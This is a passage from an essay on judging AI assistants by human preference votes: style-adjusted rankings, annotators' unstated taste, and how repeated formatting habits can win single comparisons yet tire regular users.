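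Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting the ranking for style makes it track ability better. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they checked, although each difference was small enough to be chance. Good models may format well because they organise their answers well, in which case style control removes some of the quality along with the bias. Benchmarks can't settle whether it does, because they don't measure how easy an answer is to read.

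Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and the adjusted rankings. That seems right, because the raw ranking describes the answers people actually get, and the adjusted one helps a developer who can change the formatting with an instruction.

### How far to trust a quick choice

The best argument for trusting annotators' choices is that people like things they can't put into words. Spangher and colleagues compared a model trained on the full texts and people's verdicts with one that saw only scores on stated criteria. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model was better at picking the text that people had chosen from a group. When the two models disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. A developer who overrules the labels with a written rule is likely to lose some of this unstated taste, and replaces the judgement of many readers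 with that of a few employees.

This supports learning from choices more than it supports annotation. The verdicts in that study came from people's ordinary reading and work, which Spangher and colleagues consider less artificial than side-by-side rating. They suggest that people who know they are being observed tend to fall back on preferences they can explain. The comparison also uses people's verdicts as the right answer, so it can't show that the verdicts reflect quality.

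The opposing argument is that a single comparison can't register repetition. Suppose a phrase adds 0.1 to an answer's score the first time someone reads it, and 0.02 less on each later occasion. An annotator who meets it once will choose the answer with the phrase about 52.5% of the time. For a regular user the benefit is gone by the sixth encounter, and over 20 encounters the average effect is

0.1 − 0.02 × 9.5 = −0.09

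The labels would then accurately record first impressions, but training on them would still make the assistant annoying to regular users. The numbers are invented, but regular users will quickly encounter a habit 20 times if it appears in a third of all answers.

On Compar:IA, bold type raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8% when visitors voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Visitors decide for themselves whether to continue, though, so those who voted later may have had different questions or tastes from the start. Spangher and colleagues also had two people look for qualities that raised the full model's ratings but were missing from the stated criteria. They noticed novelty, among other qualities, and overused idioms were common in the texts that the full model rated lower. An annotator who sees only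 two answers can't tell whether either is novel.

A developer could test the two views by giving some users an assistant with the habit and others one without it for several weeks. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers at the beginning and the end, and also rate the assistant as a whole. The overall rating is needed because people might keep choosing the bolder answer in any single pair while growing tired of an assistant that always writes that way.
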